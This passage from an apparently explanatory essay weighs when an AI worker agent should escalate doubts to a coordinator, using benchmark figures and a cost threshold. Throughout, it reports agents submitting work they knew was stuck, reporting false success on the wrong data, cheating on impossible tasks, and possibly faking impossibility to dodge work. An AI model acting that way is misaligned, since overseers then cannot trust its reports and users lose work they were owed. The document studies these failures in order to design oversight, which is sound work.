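| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |

Agents that couldn't ask questions solved almost none of the tasks, while agents with all the facts solved most of them. Agents that had to decide what to ask achieved only a small part of that improvement, and between 44 and 74 per cent of their questions didn't address any missing information. Some of those questions may have been sensible, because the simulated person dismissed anything that wasn't on its list.

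The benchmark is also unusually demanding, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61 per cent chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical task only 14 per cent of the time. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to Claude's result on database tasks. A worker with only one failed assumption to report would have a much easier job.

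Agents that notice a problem don't always ask about it. In 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Similarly, Grok-4.20 often recognised that its environment had changed but didn't revise its strategy. The GPT models more often acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. On new tasks, the trained model resolved more gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

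Newer agents may still find it hard to distinguish important facts from irrelevant ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. Each agent uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32 to 41 per cent of similar facts that wouldn't.

### When a report is worth the interruption

Suppose that reading and answering a report takes the coordinator 5 minutes, and that carrying on with a false assumption wastes 60. If $p$ is the probability that the assumption is false, carrying on wastes $60p$ minutes on average, so the worker should report when

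$$60p > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{5}{60} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

This assumes that a minute of the coordinator's time is worth as much as a minute of the worker's and that the report prevents the whole loss.

Once the database rejects `phone` and a new list of columns confirms that it is missing, the plan's assumption has almost certainly failed and the worker should report it. The rule is more useful when the evidence is weak. Suppose the worker notices an unfamiliar column called `contact_phone` during step 5 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has replaced `phone`. If the worker can't check, it should report this, even though its suspicion is probably wrong.

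The threshold changes with the figures, which are again invented. Suppose the coordinator spends 4 of the 5 minutes switching to the problem and 1 answering it.

| Situation | Minutes to report each doubt | Minutes lost by carrying on wrongly | Report if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubt, reported alone | 5 | 60 | 1 in 12 |
| Four doubts, reported together | 2 | 60 | 1 in 30 |
| A doubt added to a report that the worker is already sending | 1 | 60 | 1 in 60 |
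| Three workers would each lose an hour | 5 | 180 | 1 in 36 |
| A mistake would take 50 hours to undo | 5 | 3,000 | 1 in 600 |

A worker that is already reporting the missing column should also mention smaller doubts that wouldn't justify a separate report. But it shouldn't delay an urgent report until it has others to send.

The last row applies to steps such as retiring the old database. If the backup might also be unusable, the loss could be permanent, and a worker's estimate of the probability is a poor basis for such a decision, so step 12 should always wait for approval. GitLab's *Decide where human judgment stays* similarly recommends keeping people in charge of decisions that are hard to reverse and have serious consequences.

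The rule depends on the worker's estimate being roughly right. If the true chance of a false assumption is 20 per cent but the worker puts it at 5 per cent, it carries on and loses 12 minutes on average to save 5. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a related threshold for a weaker model deciding whether to hand a task to a stronger one. In its simulations, the method failed when the weaker model's confidence didn't match its actual chance of success. A developer could instead estimate $p$ by recording how often each kind of warning meant a false assumption in past runs.

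### Objections to escalation

**Too many reports will overwhelm the coordinator.** Under the basic rule, as many as 11 out of 12 borderline reports can be false alarms, and reporting may still be worthwhile. If 26 per cent of reports identify a real problem, as with Claude Opus 4.6's questions on software tasks, the coordinator spends about 19 minutes for each hour saved. But if 40 reports arrive in a day and the coordinator has an hour for them, it can answer only 12 properly. Requiring a person to approve many small actions may also provide little oversight. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that a user can approve every operation in a sequence without seeing where it leads.

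The coordinator can rank reports by the average loss each could prevent, instead of raising the threshold equally for all of them. A 1 per cent chance of losing 3,000 minutes is an average loss of 30 minutes, so it should rank above a 30 per cent chance of losing 60 minutes, which is an average loss of 18 minutes.

**The worker may misdiagnose the problem.** Agents in *STT-Arena* often did. But acting on a wrong diagnosis can do more damage than reporting it, provided the report includes the evidence so the coordinator can check the diagnosis. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that the surrounding system should decide whether a workaround is permitted, rather than an agent trying to finish the task.

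Escalation doesn't help when the agent doesn't detect a problem. One agent in the study by Jha and colleagues received a web page instead of the dataset it had requested, analysed the page as data, and reported success. The system still needs independent checks of the results to catch such failures.

Escalation may fail because the coordinator has made the same false assumption. It put `phone` in the plan, so it might reply that the column is called `phone` and tell the worker to try again. Even a person who knows the answer may not give it. In 79 sessions with 19 people, *From Questions to Decisions* found that people's replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact needed to correct it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a standard simulated user. Tests with simulated users may therefore make escalation look more useful than it is.

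If only 57 per cent of reports led to a correction, each report would save an average of 34 minutes instead of 60, and the threshold would rise from one in twelve to about one in seven. Specific questions and options, like those in the migration report, should make a useful answer more likely. If the reply contradicts the current list of columns, the worker should send the list again instead of repeating the write.

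**Idle waiting raises the threshold for reporting.** If the worker sits idle for 25 minutes before the coordinator replies, reporting takes 30 minutes in total, and the threshold rises to one in two. If the worker has 20 minutes of other useful work to do in the meantime, only 5 idle minutes remain and the threshold is one in six. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests policies for deciding when to ask if human attention is limited. Its agents have to choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time, and they can search documents for it, work out prices in the meantime, or ask a person. If a worker has nothing else to do, a deadline with an agreed default, like the one in the migration report, limits the wait.

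**An agent may avoid hard work by claiming that a task is impossible.** A model trained with too large a reward for stopping could learn to do this, and DeepSeek-V3.2's results in *STT-Arena* may partly reflect a readiness to give up. In *ImpossibleBench*, the option to flag a task reduced success on the original, solvable tasks only slightly. But even a slight reduction can matter when impossible tasks are rare. Suppose 2 tasks in 100 are impossible. If cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent, as GPT-5's did, there would be about 0.9 fewer false successes. If the agent also abandoned 1 per cent of the 98 solvable tasks, it would give up on about one task it could have finished.

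A false success is more harmful than a mistaken flag because it may go unnoticed until someone relies on it. The coordinator can see a mistaken flag and send the task back. Requiring evidence for each claim, as in the migration report, makes unfounded claims easier to catch.
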